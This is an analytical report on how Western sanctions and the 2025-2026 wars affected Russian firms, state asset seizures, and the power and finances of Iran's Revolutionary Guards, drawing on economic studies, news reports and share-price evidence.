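After Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, Western governments went much further, banning exports to Russia of goods that had made up 36 per cent of its imports by value, including electronics, aircraft parts and industrial equipment. *Trade Sanctions* (Egorov, Korovkin et al., 2025), which Nigmatulina co-wrote, studied the results up to the end of 2023 and this time found that the affected firms had lost out. It combined the bans of 35 countries with Russian customs records, which give both the country that shipped a good and the country that made it.

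Imports of the banned goods from the sanctioning countries fell by 55 per cent relative to other imports. Imports of the same goods from friendlier countries, such as China and Turkey, rose by nearly 150 per cent. Almost all of this increase was rerouting. About two-thirds of it was goods made in the sanctioning countries and passed through an intermediary. But rerouting made up for only about half the loss, and total imports of the banned products fell by 27 per cent.

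Egorov and colleagues found that revenue at firms that had imported the banned goods before the war fell by about 14 per cent relative to firms that had not, and by closer to 18 per cent in science and technology. Competitors did not make up the shortfall. Firms whose suppliers had relied on the banned goods also lost revenue.

The state also did not compensate the affected firms with contracts, although it had done so after 2014. The value of the contracts they won fell by 31 per cent relative to other firms. Secret contracts could hide some support, but it would have to be large to reverse the finding, since the firms' revenue also fell.

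Companies that had worked on military orders suffered about as much as the others. This group is broad, and a similar definition in Nigmatulina's earlier work could include firms that sold the armed forces food or printer cartridges. But imports of a short list of components that Ukrainian military intelligence considers critical to Russian weapons did not fall, and may have risen. The government seems to have maintained the supply of the most important parts while many other military suppliers faced shortages.

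Russia can replace Western loans more easily than Western machines. If a Western bank stops lending to a Russian company, a state bank can lend it roubles instead, with funding from the central bank, but neither bank can produce a foreign machine tool. Suppose Russian factories want 100 such machines and only 73 get through. A subsidy can help a missile plant outbid a car factory, but the country is still 27 short. Spending more may attract a few more smuggled machines, but it will also push up the price of those already arriving. Astrov observes in *The ‘gift of sanctions’?* that Russian aircraft makers were struggling to expand production despite generous state funding, and that import bans had the greatest effect on equipment and production inputs, which are difficult to transport and easy to monitor.

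The two episodes also differed in which firms were affected and how many. After 2014, Western governments targeted about 3,000 firms and subsidiaries, largely because they were close to the Russian state. The 2022 bans affected any firm that used the banned goods, perhaps 50,000 of them, and most had no Kremlin connections. Compensating that many firms would have cost much more, even if money could have solved their problem. The contrast is therefore good evidence that import bans can do damage that a government does not repair, but it doesn't separate the effect of the type of sanction from the effect of its scale.

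The 14 per cent is also a relative loss. According to Astrov, the Russian economy grew by 4.1 per cent in both 2023 and 2024, driven by military spending and preferential loans to the defence sector. Some firms affected by the bans may therefore have sold more than before the war, but less than they would have without them.

### Who took over the foreign companies

Hundreds of Western companies left Russia after the invasion because of sanctions, public pressure or both. A forced sale creates a rent for the buyer. If a factory is worth 100 and its owner has to accept 40 to leave, the buyer gains 60, less anything the state charges for approving the deal. The state decides who gets this gain when it chooses which buyers to approve.

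The British company Unilever, which had four factories in Russia, sold its business there in 2024. *Moscow's Audacious Asset Grab Is a Warning to Western Companies* (Hecker, 2026) reports that the buyer was Alexei Sagal's company Arnest, which already owned several other departed Western brands. This made Arnest a major beneficiary of the Western exit, although its purchases alone don't prove that Sagal has close ties to the government.

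The family connection is clearer in the case of Aptar, an American packaging company. Its Russian business went to a company run by a nephew of Ramzan Kadyrov, Chechnya's long-time leader, according to the Ukrainian news report *Росія прискорила конфіскацію приватних активів для фінансування війни* (h.ua, 2026). The transfer benefited a regime insider's family, but the report does not suggest that any security service received the business or its income.

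Iran's Guards took over gas projects that foreign companies had abandoned, but Russia has also taken businesses whose owners wanted to stay. Nestlé and the French supermarket chain Auchan had resisted years of pressure to leave. In September 2026, the government put both under temporary administration, which replaces a company's management and, in Hecker's view, could end in confiscation. It had done the same to the Danish brewer Carlsberg and the French food company Danone in 2023. The Kremlin calls such seizures a response to "acts of war" by "unfriendly countries". Sanctions may have given it a pretext for taking these businesses, but they had not left them vacant.

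### Seizures from Russian owners

The state has also taken businesses from Russians, often through corruption or fraud cases. In June 2026, it confiscated assets worth 550 billion roubles ($7.6 billion) linked to Vadim Moshkovich, the jailed billionaire who founded Rusagro, one of the country's biggest agricultural companies. The Moscow Times' *Russia Confiscates $7.6Bln in Assets in Largest Nationalization Yet* (2026) describes this as apparently the largest seizure of the recent wave.

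The available figures conflict on whether seizures are increasing. NV's *No one is safe*, a summary of a Wall Street Journal investigation, reports that seizures made up 40 per cent of the value of all Russian mergers and acquisitions in 2026, up from more than 20 per cent in 2025 and 7 per cent in 2024. But Kommersant's *Активы пошли другим путем* (2026) cites an analysis of court cases by the law firm NSP, which valued the assets seized from January to August 2026 at 980 billion roubles, down from 2 trillion a year earlier.

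Both figures could be right only if ordinary deals had collapsed so far that the whole market shrank by about three-quarters, because seizures would have halved in value while their share nearly doubled. More likely, the two sources count different things or date the same seizures differently. The 40 per cent figure is therefore weak evidence that the state is taking more property than before, but it does suggest that a large part of the property now changing hands in Russia is transferred under compulsion.

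We also can't attribute most of these seizures to sanctions. NV notes that the state has nationalised private businesses throughout Vladimir Putin's rule, and that the government now needs money for a costly war. Sanctions have contributed to that need by reducing some of its energy revenue. They may also have made Russian owners' wealth easier for prosecutors to seize by keeping more of it in Russia. Astrov argues that freezing rich Russians' property in the West destroyed the West's reputation as a safe haven, so more of their capital became available for investment at home.

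### Friends, state companies and security officials

By law, confiscated property should go to the highest bidder at a public auction, but more than 90 per cent of it ends up with state corporations or longtime friends of Putin, according to Arnold Khachaturov, who heads Cedar, a research centre on Russia. That estimate combines two different kinds of beneficiary. When a state corporation acquires a factory, the government gains an asset it can use for the war or sell later, though the corporation's managers may also find ways to profit. The gain is private if a friend of the president acquires the factory cheaply.

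Loyal businessmen can also lose their property or face prison. Konstantin Strukov had received a state medal by Putin's decree, but the authorities confiscated his assets in 2025. Moshkovich met Putin in the Kremlin on the day of the 2022 invasion, and now faces up to 15 years in prison. The number of dollar billionaires in Russia has risen since the start of the war, but the total can rise even when many individual billionaires are replaced. As property passes to a smaller circle, its members can grow richer even while many former insiders are ruined.

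Police and prosecutors' gains in power are better documented than their gains in money. NV reports that economists believe the authorities often rely on fabricated or contrived charges. If so, the officials who decide whom to investigate have leverage over almost any owner, including those they never charge. In autumn 2026, reports emerged that wealthy Russians, alarmed by the nationalisations, had "voluntarily" given hundreds of billions of roubles to the state. That money went to the federal budget, and neither those payments nor the figures on confiscated assets show how much individual officers receive.

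Officials who run the seizures aren't secure either, because their power to take companies comes from their office and they can lose it suddenly. In July 2026, Prosecutor General Alexander Gutsan dismissed the senior official who had led the wartime campaign, according to The Moscow Times' *Prosecutor General Ousts Official Overseeing Wartime Corporate Asset Seizures* (2026).

Ukrainian attacks have given the state another reason to take control of companies. In August 2026, Putin signed a decree that lets the government temporarily take over refineries, communications systems and other critical infrastructure if the owners fail to protect them from drones. An owner who can't afford air defences may therefore lose control of a refinery that drones haven't hit. At least 167 facilities could be affected by the decree.

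## How the wars of 2025 and 2026 changed the Guards' power in Iran

Bombing can give a security service power in ways that sanctions can't. Sanctions work slowly, so ministers have time to argue about the response. After an air raid, someone has to decide within hours whether to retaliate, and often only the officers who control the missiles are able to. Other officials would normally contest this power, but they accept it in an emergency because delay seems more dangerous. The officers can keep it after the emergency if they use it to fill posts or change rules.

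Attacks can also kill the civilians who would have restrained the commanders. They make secrecy easier to justify, because an announced meeting place can become a target. They destroy roads and power stations, which a service with its own construction company can earn money rebuilding. But attacks also kill commanders, and a service that failed to protect the country may lose the ruler's confidence.

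### From June 2025 to December 2026

Most of the dates in this table come from the Council on Foreign Relations' *Conflict With Iran*.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| June 13–23, 2025 | Israel attacks nuclear sites, missile factories, senior officers and scientists; the United States bombs three nuclear sites; President Trump announces a ceasefire |
| Late December 2025–January 2026 | Protests over the economy spread across Iran, and security forces kill thousands of people |
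| February 28, 2026 | The United States and Israel attack; strikes kill Supreme Leader Ali Khamenei |
| March 8 | Clerics choose his son Mojtaba as successor |
| April 7–13 | The two sides agree a ceasefire; the United States begins a naval blockade of Iranian ports |
| June 14 | Pakistan announces an interim peace agreement |
| July | The agreement collapses, and the United States resumes bombing and restores the blockade |
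| August–September | After a pause, the two sides resume more limited attacks |
| Early December | The blockade continues, and Iran says the Strait of Hormuz is closed |

The Council on Foreign Relations estimates that more than 6,000 protesters were killed, with over 17,000 further reports under investigation, while the Institute for the Study of War refers to tens of thousands killed.

The June agreement began to break down within two weeks, when the United States blamed Iran for drone attacks on two ships and retaliated, according to the Arms Control Association's *Fighting Mars U.S.-Iranian Pledges to End War, Restart Nuclear Talks*. By mid-July, American aircraft were striking bridges and power stations. Michigan Public's *The U.S. and Iran blow past red lines* (2026) reports Iran's count of at least 46 dead in that round.

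### How the Guards got their candidate

Only the Assembly of Experts, a body of 88 senior clerics, can appoint Iran's supreme leader. NDTV reported that after Ali Khamenei's death, his powers passed to a temporary council made up of the head of the judiciary, a cleric and President Masoud Pezeshkian.

*Intrigue, Power Plays and Rivalries* (Fassihi, 2026), a New York Times account, draws on interviews with 12 officials, clerics, Guards members and people connected with the leader's office. Khamenei had given his advisers the names of three possible successors, and his son Mojtaba was not among them. The Guards' new commander, Ahmad Vahidi, backed Mojtaba anyway. Pezeshkian wanted a more moderate leader, and so did Ali Larijani, who headed the Supreme National Security Council and was running the country in practice.

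Mojtaba won the necessary two-thirds in an online vote on March 3. Larijani stopped the announcement, pointing out that Trump and Israel's defence minister had threatened to kill any successor. The delay gave the moderates time to challenge the result. They argued that the constitution required members to vote in person, and two of the late leader's aides produced a written will opposing hereditary succession.

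On March 7, Pezeshkian apologised to the Gulf states for Iranian attacks and said the attacks would stop. Furious Guards generals pressed the assembly to hold a final vote at once, and Hossein Taeb, a former head of the Guards' intelligence organisation, telephoned all 88 members. The next day, the clerics agreed that wartime rules made a remote vote legitimate, and couriers collected their sealed ballots. Mojtaba received 59 votes, just enough for two-thirds of the 88 members.

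The Guards used the war to justify haste, and the clerics used it to settle the constitutional objection. Hafezi and McDowall (2026) report in *Iran's new leader, still silent, was elevated by the Revolutionary Guards*, citing five Iranian sources, that the Guards said the war required a quick choice and a candidate who would defy the United States. But the bombing also worked against the Guards for a few days, because the threat to Mojtaba's life was Larijani's reason for delay.

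The evidence that the Guards threatened clerics is weaker than the evidence that they lobbied them. A reformist former official told Hafezi and McDowall that the Guards had threatened Mojtaba's critics, and IranWire reported threats against assembly members' families. The Institute for the Study of War repeats the allegation but cites the New York Times and IranWire and adds no evidence of its own. Before the final vote, Iran International reported that at least eight members planned to boycott a session over "heavy pressure" from the Guards. Nearly all these sources are anonymous, and those on the losing side had reason to blame intimidation.

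According to Fassihi, anger at the United States and Israel over the attacks also made many clerics prefer a successor who would continue Khamenei's policies and avenge his death. Some of the 59 might therefore have voted for Mojtaba without any pressure from the Guards.

### Who has governed since March

Larijani soon ceased to be a rival. Jalilvand lists him with Khamenei among the political leaders the war eliminated. A former Guards commander took his post on the security council, and another, Mohsen Rezaei, took it over in August. Pezeshkian survived but backed down over his apology to the Gulf states.

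Sharifi reports in *Iran's Khamenei Rebuilds A Command Structure Gutted By War* that in August Mojtaba made six military appointments in 48 hours to fill gaps in the command. He confirmed Vahidi as commander of the Guards and told him to prepare "powerful offensive operations against the enemy". Taeb took over the Basij militia, with instructions to build a neighbourhood intelligence network. Ali Abdollahi, another Guards veteran, became head of the general staff, which coordinates the Guards and the regular army.

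These appointments favoured one circle of Guards officers over others. Many of the commanders whom Ali Khamenei had promoted were dead. Taeb had served in the same battalion as Mojtaba during the Iran–Iraq War, but Ali Khamenei had dismissed him in 2022. Rezaei's relations with the elder Khamenei had been strained for decades. In the Associated Press' *After 6 months of war, hardliners consolidate power in Iran* (2026), the analyst Sascha Bruchmann describes the new leadership as a clique of older senior officers who have served together for decades.

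Guards veterans also disagree about negotiations. Mohammad Ali Jafari, a former Guards commander close to Mojtaba, has argued against talking to Washington until it meets demands such as lifting sanctions and paying reparations. Mohammad Bagher Ghalibaf, the speaker of parliament and a former head of the Guards' air force, has led the talks and still favours them. The June agreement suggests supporters of a deal could sometimes prevail. But the Institute for the Study of War judges that Ghalibaf lacks the influence to win serious concessions from the rest of the leadership.

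Civilian officials still disagree in public, despite attempts to silence them. In late August, Mojtaba's account warned officials not to discuss poor economic conditions. State media nevertheless published an address in which Pezeshkian linked those conditions to the war, sanctions and the blockade, though he may have recorded it before the warning. One of his vice presidents said Iran should stop enriching uranium if that would prevent American strikes on its industry, according to the Institute for the Study of War's *Iran Update, August 28, 2026* (2026).

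Mojtaba has not appeared in public or on video since the strike that killed his father. He communicates in writing or through deputies, so outsiders can't easily tell his decisions from theirs. On November 30, Rezaei, wearing his Guards uniform, told CNN that Iran would keep the strait closed until Washington accepted seven conditions. Azizi describes Rezaei as in effect the leader's representative on war and peace.

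The Guards have also sought a larger role in economic policy by describing it as warfare. In *IRGC* (2026), from the Iranian state broadcaster Press TV, they call the economy the main battlefield and offer the government "strategic cooperation" against the enemy's economic pressure.

### Contracts without money to pay for them

Jalilvand argues that the war gave the Guards three new opportunities to make money: rebuilding what the bombs destroyed, evading the blockade and charging ships to use the Strait of Hormuz. He wrote in June, before the interim agreement collapsed and the United States restored the blockade. Most of the gains he describes are possible future income.

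Preliminary estimates of the damage run to several hundred billion dollars, and some exceed half of Iran's annual output before the war. The Guards' conglomerate, Khatam al-Anbiya, has the engineers and machinery for rebuilding, and the Guards have more political influence now than when they first went into construction. Jalilvand expects private companies to do much of the work as subcontractors while the Guards take most of the profit.

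However, Khatam can profit from rebuilding only if someone pays for the work. ENR's *Middle East, Iran Conflict and UAE Mandate Put Squeeze on Construction Labor* gives one estimate of the total cost, $270 billion. Spread over ten years, that would be $27 billion a year, about half of what Iran earned from oil in 2023. The June agreement promised $300 billion for reconstruction, according to the Washington Examiner's *Timeline*, but that money became less likely when the agreement collapsed.

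NIAC, an Iranian-American advocacy group, adds that Iran has limited access to foreign loans and imported machinery and has lost 25 to 30 per cent of its steelmaking capacity. Its central bank has warned that economic recovery could take more than a decade. The Guards may not get the best contracts either. ENR, a construction industry magazine, expects Chinese firms to dominate the rebuilding and Khatam to do civil engineering.

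### Smuggling through a blockade

The American blockade made Iran conceal more of its shipping and move more goods overland. Jalilvand argues that this made the Guards' smuggling networks more valuable, much as sanctions had done. But warships can also stop tankers that, under sanctions alone, could still reach buyers willing to take the risk.

Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of US Central Command, said the blockade had prevented at least $25 billion of crude exports by mid-October. The highest prewar estimate of the Guards' share of crude exports was half. At that share, they would have lost about $12.5 billion in sales, although Iran may be able to sell some of the oil later.

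Ma (2026) reports in *Iran is running out of money and can't even pay its troops* that Iran was still receiving payments for oil that had been at sea before the blockade resumed, but that these could end in December. In late November, the commander of Iran's navy said that the country's ports were active and that the navy was breaking through the blockade, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Senior IRGC officials vow to break US blockade on Strait of Hormuz*. He had an interest in exaggerating his success. If the blockade stops most of Iran's oil exports, the Guards could earn less than they did before the war, even if they handle all the oil that gets out.

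### What the Hormuz fees have earned

After the war began, Iran attacked and threatened ships in the Strait of Hormuz, which normally carries about a fifth of the world's oil and gas trade. It then offered passage to ships that let the Guards vet them. Fortune (2026) reported in March that at least two vessels had paid. In early May, Iran created the Persian Gulf Strait Authority to collect fees. Jalilvand considers the authority largely an administrative front for the Guards.

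Some reports put the toll for the Strait of Hormuz as high as $2 million a tanker, although Iran's embassy in India denied that figure. On April 23, bne IntelliNews' *Iran says first Hormuz toll revenue deposited at central bank* (2026) reported a deputy speaker of parliament's announcement that the central bank had received the first toll payments. He gave no amount, and UNB, a Bangladeshi news agency, noted that nobody could independently verify his claim. If he was right, the first payments went to the state, even though the Guards controlled access to the strait.

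In early May, about two months into the war, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said Iran had collected less than $1.3 million in total (Schreck and Lidman 2026, *Iran has collected a ‘pittance’ of less than $1.3 million*). That is less than the highest reported charge for a single tanker. Bessent had an obvious motive to play down the revenue, but no public evidence shows that Iran collected much more.

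The hoped-for sums are thousands of times larger. A 5 per cent fee on crude oil would bring in $18 billion to $25 billion a year, according to an August article in Fortune (2026). The energy analyst Bob McNally told the magazine that Iran knew other countries would not allow it to charge heavy tolls. Washington has also warned shipping companies that they could face sanctions for paying Iran.

Iran's ability to collect fees seems to have weakened since the spring. Ma reports that oil was flowing at close to its prewar level by October because Iran's neighbours were exporting under American military protection. In December, the Guards' navy vowed to halt all of the region's oil exports, and Press TV's *IRGC vows ‘complete halt to regional oil exports’* (2026) reported an explosion on a tanker making what it called an illegal passage. The Guards can still endanger ships, but this doesn't show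 that they can collect fees from them.

### Does the state depend on the Guards' money?

Jalilvand also claims that the Iranian state has come to rely on hard currency collected by the Guards, who used to rely on the state for money. Suppose the government needs $500 million to import wheat. If the central bank holds the oil revenue, the government can order the payment. If a Guards front company holds it in an account in China, the government has to ask the Guards to release it. They can delay or demand something in return, even if the money legally belongs to the state.

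The war could increase this dependence even if the Guards collect no more than before. Bombing destroys factories and puts people out of work, so tax revenue falls and whatever oil money remains matters more. Tax rises and spending cuts had already failed to make up for lost oil revenue.

Jalilvand gives no figure for the dependence. According to Ma, oil typically provides about a third of the state budget. If the Guards handled half of oil exports and passed on all the proceeds, they would have supplied about a sixth of the budget. That share understates their leverage over imports, because the government can tax or print rials but needs dollars or yuan to buy foreign wheat.

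The Guards also depend on the government for money. Cooper said in October that the government was withholding pay from workers in several sectors, including members of the Guards, and that the Guards were not paying their troops. If the Guards had plenty of money of their own, we would expect them to pay their men, especially with unrest growing. Senior officers may have kept money abroad while ordinary soldiers go without. Cooper's account also calls for some caution because he commands one side in the war.

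### What the Guards lost

The February strikes killed the Guards' commander and many other top generals. Later American attacks hit Guards positions near the strait and destroyed a port tower that Washington said the Guards used to monitor shipping. US forces also destroyed five Iranian oil tankers in September. The Guards' companies had to operate in an economy with badly damaged industry and inflation that was near 90 per cent by October.

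*The Real Test for Iran Comes After the War*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, suggests that the economic damage may matter more than the military losses. It adds that if relations with the Gulf states worsen, Iran could lose access to the regional banks and traders that helped it withstand earlier pressure.

The Guards are therefore probably poorer than they would have been without the war. They may hold a larger share of what remains, because civilian firms and the treasury have suffered too, but nobody has the figures to show it. The evidence is stronger that they gained political power. Generals pushed through their choice of leader and made the president back down, and they and their former colleagues now hold most of the posts that decide on war and negotiations. But it is unclear how far the Guards as an organisation control policy, because Mojtaba is consolidating his own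 power through officers personally loyal to him.

### A new shift or an old trend?

Jalilvand concludes that the war consolidated and extended the Guards' economic power without changing the basic structure of Iran's economy. That seems right, since the Guards had already spent two decades taking over contracts and oil sales. He also writes that the war failed to weaken them economically in any strategic sense. The unpaid troops and lost exports of the blockade's later months make this harder to accept, but the setback could be temporary if the Guards keep their companies and smuggling networks.

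The war made more difference to who rules Iran. Fassihi's sources thought Mojtaba Khamenei would probably not have become leader if his father, Ali, had died naturally. In peacetime, the assembly could have met in person and taken longer, and Larijani would have been harder to remove. A succession was likely soon even without the war, because Ali Khamenei was in his mid-eighties, and Alfoneh had predicted in 2019 that the next leader would be beholden to the Guards.

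Israel also killed senior officers in the June 2025 war, but Ali Khamenei survived and the Guards did not get to install a new leader. One of Hafezi and McDowall's sources said that Khamenei had been able to restrain the Guards by balancing their views against those of politicians and clerics. The comparison is rough because the 2026 war was also much longer and more destructive, but it suggests that killing Khamenei increased the Guards' political power more than the bombing did.

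## Whether security institutions end up richer

A security service can gain political power and still run short of money, as the reports of unpaid Guards in October 2026 suggest. Its income comes from the state budget and from its own businesses, and sanctions can raise one while lowering the other.

### Less revenue, more demand for arms

Sanctions affect military budgets in two ways. The income effect lowers them, because a government that earns less has less to spend on everything. The security effect raises them, because a government that feels threatened by foreigners or its own people wants to spend more on soldiers and weapons.

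Suppose a government has revenue of 100 and spends 20 on the military, and sanctions cut its revenue to 80. If the military keeps its fifth of the budget, it gets 16. To get 20 again it would need a quarter, and schools, hospitals and subsidies would lose 4 on top of the cuts they already face. Even a weak security effect will raise the military's share of the budget, but the effect has to be strong to leave the military with more money than before.

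*Economic Sanctions and Military Expenditure in Iran* (Farzanegan, 2023) reviews attempts to determine which effect is larger. An early study by Chun covered five oil-rich countries, including Iran, from 1997 to 2007. When oil revenue fell, defence budgets either grew or fell by less than revenue did, so Chun concluded that cutting a country's oil income would probably not limit its military. But oil prices rose for most of those years, so this conclusion rests on few falls in revenue.

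Farzanegan found nearly the reverse in a longer run of Iranian data, from 1959 to 2007. After an unexpected drop in oil and gas revenue, military and domestic security spending stayed lower for five years, while civilian spending, such as education and health, fell at first and then rose. These results imply that the security services lost money and a share of government spending. However, the study uses falling oil revenue as a stand-in for sanctions. A fall in the world oil price makes a government poorer without creating a new foreign threat, so this method probably captures the income effect of sanctions and misses much of the security effect.

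### What happened to Iran's military budget

Farzanegan and the economist Sajjad Dizaji later measured sanctions directly, grading those on Iran in each year from 1960 to 2017 on a scale from 0 (none) to 3 (extensive). Each step up reduced military spending by about 33 per cent in the long run. If each step removes a third of the remaining spending, going from no sanctions to extensive ones would cut it by about 70 per cent.

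The long-run effect is larger than the immediate one because military budgets change slowly. In a model of this kind, this year's spending depends partly on last year's, so a cut carries over into later budgets. For instance, if a new round of sanctions immediately cuts spending by 13 per cent, and 60 per cent of any cut carries over to the next year, the total cut eventually reaches 13 ÷ (1 − 0.6), or about a third.

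The number of countries imposing sanctions made a large difference. Bourse & Bazaar's *Do Sanctions Really Constrain Iran’s Military Spending?*, a summary of the study, reports that multilateral sanctions reduced military spending by 77 per cent in the long run. They also reduced it as a share of national output. American sanctions alone had a negative effect that the economists couldn't distinguish from zero.

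The 77 per cent estimate is hard to accept. Multilateral sanctions covered a single unbroken period, 2006 to 2015, so the estimate may include the effects of anything else that held down military spending in those years. Actual spending fell by 30 per cent over the period. The model also holds Iran's output and oil revenue constant, although the income effect works mainly by reducing them. It isn't clear how sanctions could have cut spending by three-quarters other than by making the country poorer. The direction of the effect is more believable than its size, especially as spending rose again after sanctions relief in 2016.

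Farzanegan also estimated what Iran would have spent on its military without the 2012 oil embargo, using the synthetic control method, which builds an artificial comparison country out of real ones. The comparison country was 44 per cent Angola, 33 per cent Nigeria, 18 per cent Ecuador and 5 per cent Saudi Arabia, a mix chosen to match Iran's military spending per person before 2012. Farzanegan excluded countries that had been through a war, a revolution or sanctions. From 2013 to 2015, Iran spent about $117 less per person each year than the comparison country, or about $9 billion a year for a population of nearly 80 million.

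This is better evidence of cause and effect because it compares Iran with other oil producers over the same period. But more than three-quarters of the comparison is based on Angola and Nigeria, which had no conflict like Iran's with Israel and the United States. The rial also lost much of its value in 2012 and 2013, so a budget that paid for the same number of soldiers could have looked much smaller in dollars.

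### Studies that seem to disagree

In *Sanction Failure* (2016), McDonald and Reitano used Iranian data from 1959 to 2007 and found that sanctions had held back Iran's development, but that a growing defence sector offset the damage. Farzanegan had already found that, over the same years, a rise in military spending was followed by faster economic growth in the short run.

McDonald and Reitano sought to explain economic growth, though, and did not directly estimate how sanctions changed the military budget. Their data also end in 2007, only a year after the first UN sanctions. For most of the period Iran faced American sanctions or none, and Dizaji and Farzanegan found no clear effect of American sanctions either. Both results could be right if Iran was able to keep building up its defence sector until its other customers and bankers joined the sanctions.

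The best support for a relative gain comes from Zeng and Dür's *Shock and Awe*, which covers 166 countries from 1962 to 2015. They accept earlier findings that sanctioned countries spend less on their militaries in absolute terms, but find that governments hit by a sudden increase in sanctions gave the military a larger share of their resources in the short run. Zeng and Dür argue that this signals resolve abroad and strengthens a government's hold at home. The tendency was weaker in countries well integrated into world trade. They suggest that less integrated countries have more reason to invest in the military while they can still afford it.

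Iran doesn't fit this pattern well, because its military share fell under multilateral sanctions. An average over 166 countries can hide many exceptions, and a rise in the first year or two can reverse as the money runs out.

### What official budgets leave out

Published budgets are a poor record of what Iran's armed forces receive. The draft budget for the year from March 2025 allocated them 47 per cent of its oil export revenue, or 5.61 quadrillion rials (roughly $12.6 billion). The rest of the government got 43 per cent (Therme 2024, *Behind Iran’s Surging Military Budget*).

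The armed forces' 47 per cent share of the oil money was four times their share in the original budget for the year before. But according to parliament's research centre, the government had already raised the share during that year without announcing it, and the increase from the revised figure was only 24 per cent. This implies that the share had risen from about 12 per cent to about 38 per cent within the earlier year, so the original budget left out more than two-thirds of the oil money allotted to the armed forces that year. Therme adds that the 47 per cent excludes a so-called hidden budget.

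The government's payments to the Guards in crude oil could also distort the estimates for 2013 to 2015. If the spending data left out that oil, part of the apparent fall of $117 a person was only a change in how the government paid the Guards.

Exchange rates make the totals even less certain. Therme cites Iran's military spending in 2023 as $43.8 billion at the government's fixed rate and $7.41 billion at another rate introduced in 2018. This sixfold difference is larger than any effect of sanctions that these studies report.

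The armed forces' growing allotment is evidence that a military can get more money while sanctions are in force, but weaker evidence that sanctions were the reason. Iran and Israel had attacked each other directly in 2024, and Therme attributes the increase largely to fear of Israel and the United States and to the risk of unrest at home. The allotment covered the regular army as well as the Guards. It was also only a plan, and the armed forces still had to find buyers for the oil.

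### What share prices showed during the nuclear talks

Economists can't see the Guards' accounts, so they look at the share prices of some of the Guards' companies. *On Target?* (Draca, Garred and colleagues, 2022) used prices on the Tehran Stock Exchange to find out who stood to gain from the end of sanctions. If insiders' companies were benefiting from sanctions, news of a deal to end them should have made those companies' shares fall.

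American, European and UN sanctions documents named 75 companies and other bodies as belonging to the Guards or to Setad, a conglomerate that the supreme leader controls. Six of these were listed on the stock exchange, and the 75 also held stakes in another 44 listed companies. Draca and colleagues treated these 50 as the insiders' companies. The insiders' holdings in them were worth about $12.2 billion, a tenth of the market. They compared these companies with 88 listed companies that had no known connection to the Guards or Setad. They left out firms with distant or doubtful connections, and firms that supplied the nuclear programme, since a deal would affect the suppliers' business in other ways.

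The most important test was the interim agreement that Iran and six world powers reached in Geneva in November 2013. The last round of talks opened a few hours after the exchange had closed for its weekend. When trading resumed on Saturday, investors had two days of encouraging reports to act on, and the negotiators announced the agreement early on Sunday, before the market opened again. Draca and colleagues compared those two trading days with the previous sixty:

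R_it = α_i + φ · Geneva_t + θ · (Target_i × Geneva_t) + u_it

R is the percentage return on company i's shares on day t, and α is that company's usual return. Geneva equals 1 on the two days after the talks and 0 on the others. Target equals 1 for the insiders' companies, and u covers everything else that moved the price. So φ measures how far ordinary companies' returns rose above their usual level after the talks, and φ + θ measures the same for the insiders' companies.

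| Event | Ordinary companies | Insiders' companies |
|---|---|---|
| Geneva agreement, each of two days | +0.65 points | +1.90 points |
| Trump's election in November 2016, one day | −1.67 points | −2.96 points |

Over the two days, the insiders' companies gained 3.8 percentage points, which added about $465 million to the value of the Guards' and Setad's holdings. Other companies also gained, so sanctions were hurting companies that foreign governments did not want to target. But the insiders' companies gained about three times as much. Nigmatulina found the reverse in Russia, where sanctioned firms outperformed their neighbours.

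Draca and colleagues ran the same comparison on all 388 two-day windows from April 2012 to July 2015, and none showed a larger gap between the two groups. The gap was also nearly the same when they compared companies within the same industry. A deal could also raise share prices by making war less likely, but changes in the betting odds of an airstrike on Iran had a similar effect on both groups.

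The insiders' companies had lagged behind the others in the weeks before Geneva, so some of their gain might have been a rebound. The economists therefore also counted news articles about the negotiations on every trading day until the final agreement of July 2015. Share prices in both groups rose on days with more coverage, and those of the insiders' companies rose about twice as much. The insiders' holdings gained a total of $1.2 billion to $1.3 billion on the seven or eight days of clearest diplomatic progress, depending on the news database.

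Shares in companies linked to the Guards reacted more strongly than others throughout. Shares in companies linked to Setad did so only after June 2013, when the US Treasury sanctioned Setad's network. American officials later said they had targeted Setad to push Ali Khamenei back into serious talks. The timing is consistent with that plan, although share prices can't show why Khamenei agreed to negotiate.

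### Why the insiders' share of the cost matters

Draca and colleagues also give a simple model of how much damage sanctions must do to change a policy. Let b be the value that the rulers place on the policy. Let α be how much more they care about their own income than about other people's, and β the fraction of the cost of sanctions that falls on them. The total cost to the country then has to reach

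y = b / (αβ + 1 − β)

Suppose the policy is worth 30 to the rulers, and they care three times as much about their own income as about anyone else's. If they bear the whole cost of the sanctions (β = 1), a cost of 10 is enough to offset the policy's value. If they bear a fifth of the cost, it has to reach about 21, and if they bear none, 30.

The model restricts the rulers' share of the cost to zero or more, so it leaves out insiders who profit overall. The same formula can cover them if the share is allowed to be negative. If the rulers gain a fifth of what the country loses (β = −0.2), sanctions must cost the country 50 to change the rulers' minds, five times as much as when the cost falls on them alone. If they gain half of what it loses, no amount of damage is enough. Sanctions can therefore fail even when profits from evasion are well below the country's losses.

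Share prices in 2013 suggest that β was positive for the listed companies. They can't be used to estimate β for the Guards as a whole, because most of the Guards' businesses weren't listed.

### What changed after 2016

Donald Trump opposed the nuclear agreement, and his election in November 2016 surprised investors. The insiders' companies again moved more than the others, this time falling further. Draca and colleagues used the episode to estimate how much full sanctions relief would add to the value of the insiders' listed holdings. Betting odds suggest that the probability of a Trump presidency rose by 80 percentage points overnight. Draca and colleagues assumed that his victory raised the probability of American sanctions returning by 50 percentage points, and that American sanctions accounted for half the cost of all the sanctions. On those assumptions, full relief would have raised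 the holdings' value by about 15 per cent, or $1.8 billion. Changing either assumption would change the estimate a lot.

From the week of the election until the United States left the agreement in May 2018, news about sanctions no longer affected the insiders' companies more than other companies. Sanctions policy may have stopped hitting them especially hard, but the news also now included Iranian missile tests and a naval confrontation, which investors might well judge differently from progress in talks. The data stop before the American oil and banking sanctions came back in full that November, so they can't show whether the Guards' companies suffered from those sanctions or profited from them.

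### Profiting from sanctions and from relief

The share prices are compatible with the evidence that the Guards won contracts and oil sales because of sanctions, since relief would not return Iran to its position before sanctions. A Guards company might take over a project from a departing foreign rival, earn more than it ever had, and then expect to earn still more once it could import equipment again. Its shares would rise on news of a deal even though sanctions had made it richer.

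The Guards also have several kinds of business. This invented organisation has three, and the figures are its yearly profits.

| | Sanctions | Limited deal | Full opening |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evading sanctions and selling oil | 30 | 25 | 5 |
| Contracts that foreign rivals would like | 30 | 30 | 10 |
| Factories that need foreign parts and loans | 10 | 30 | 40 |
| Total | 70 | 85 | 55 |

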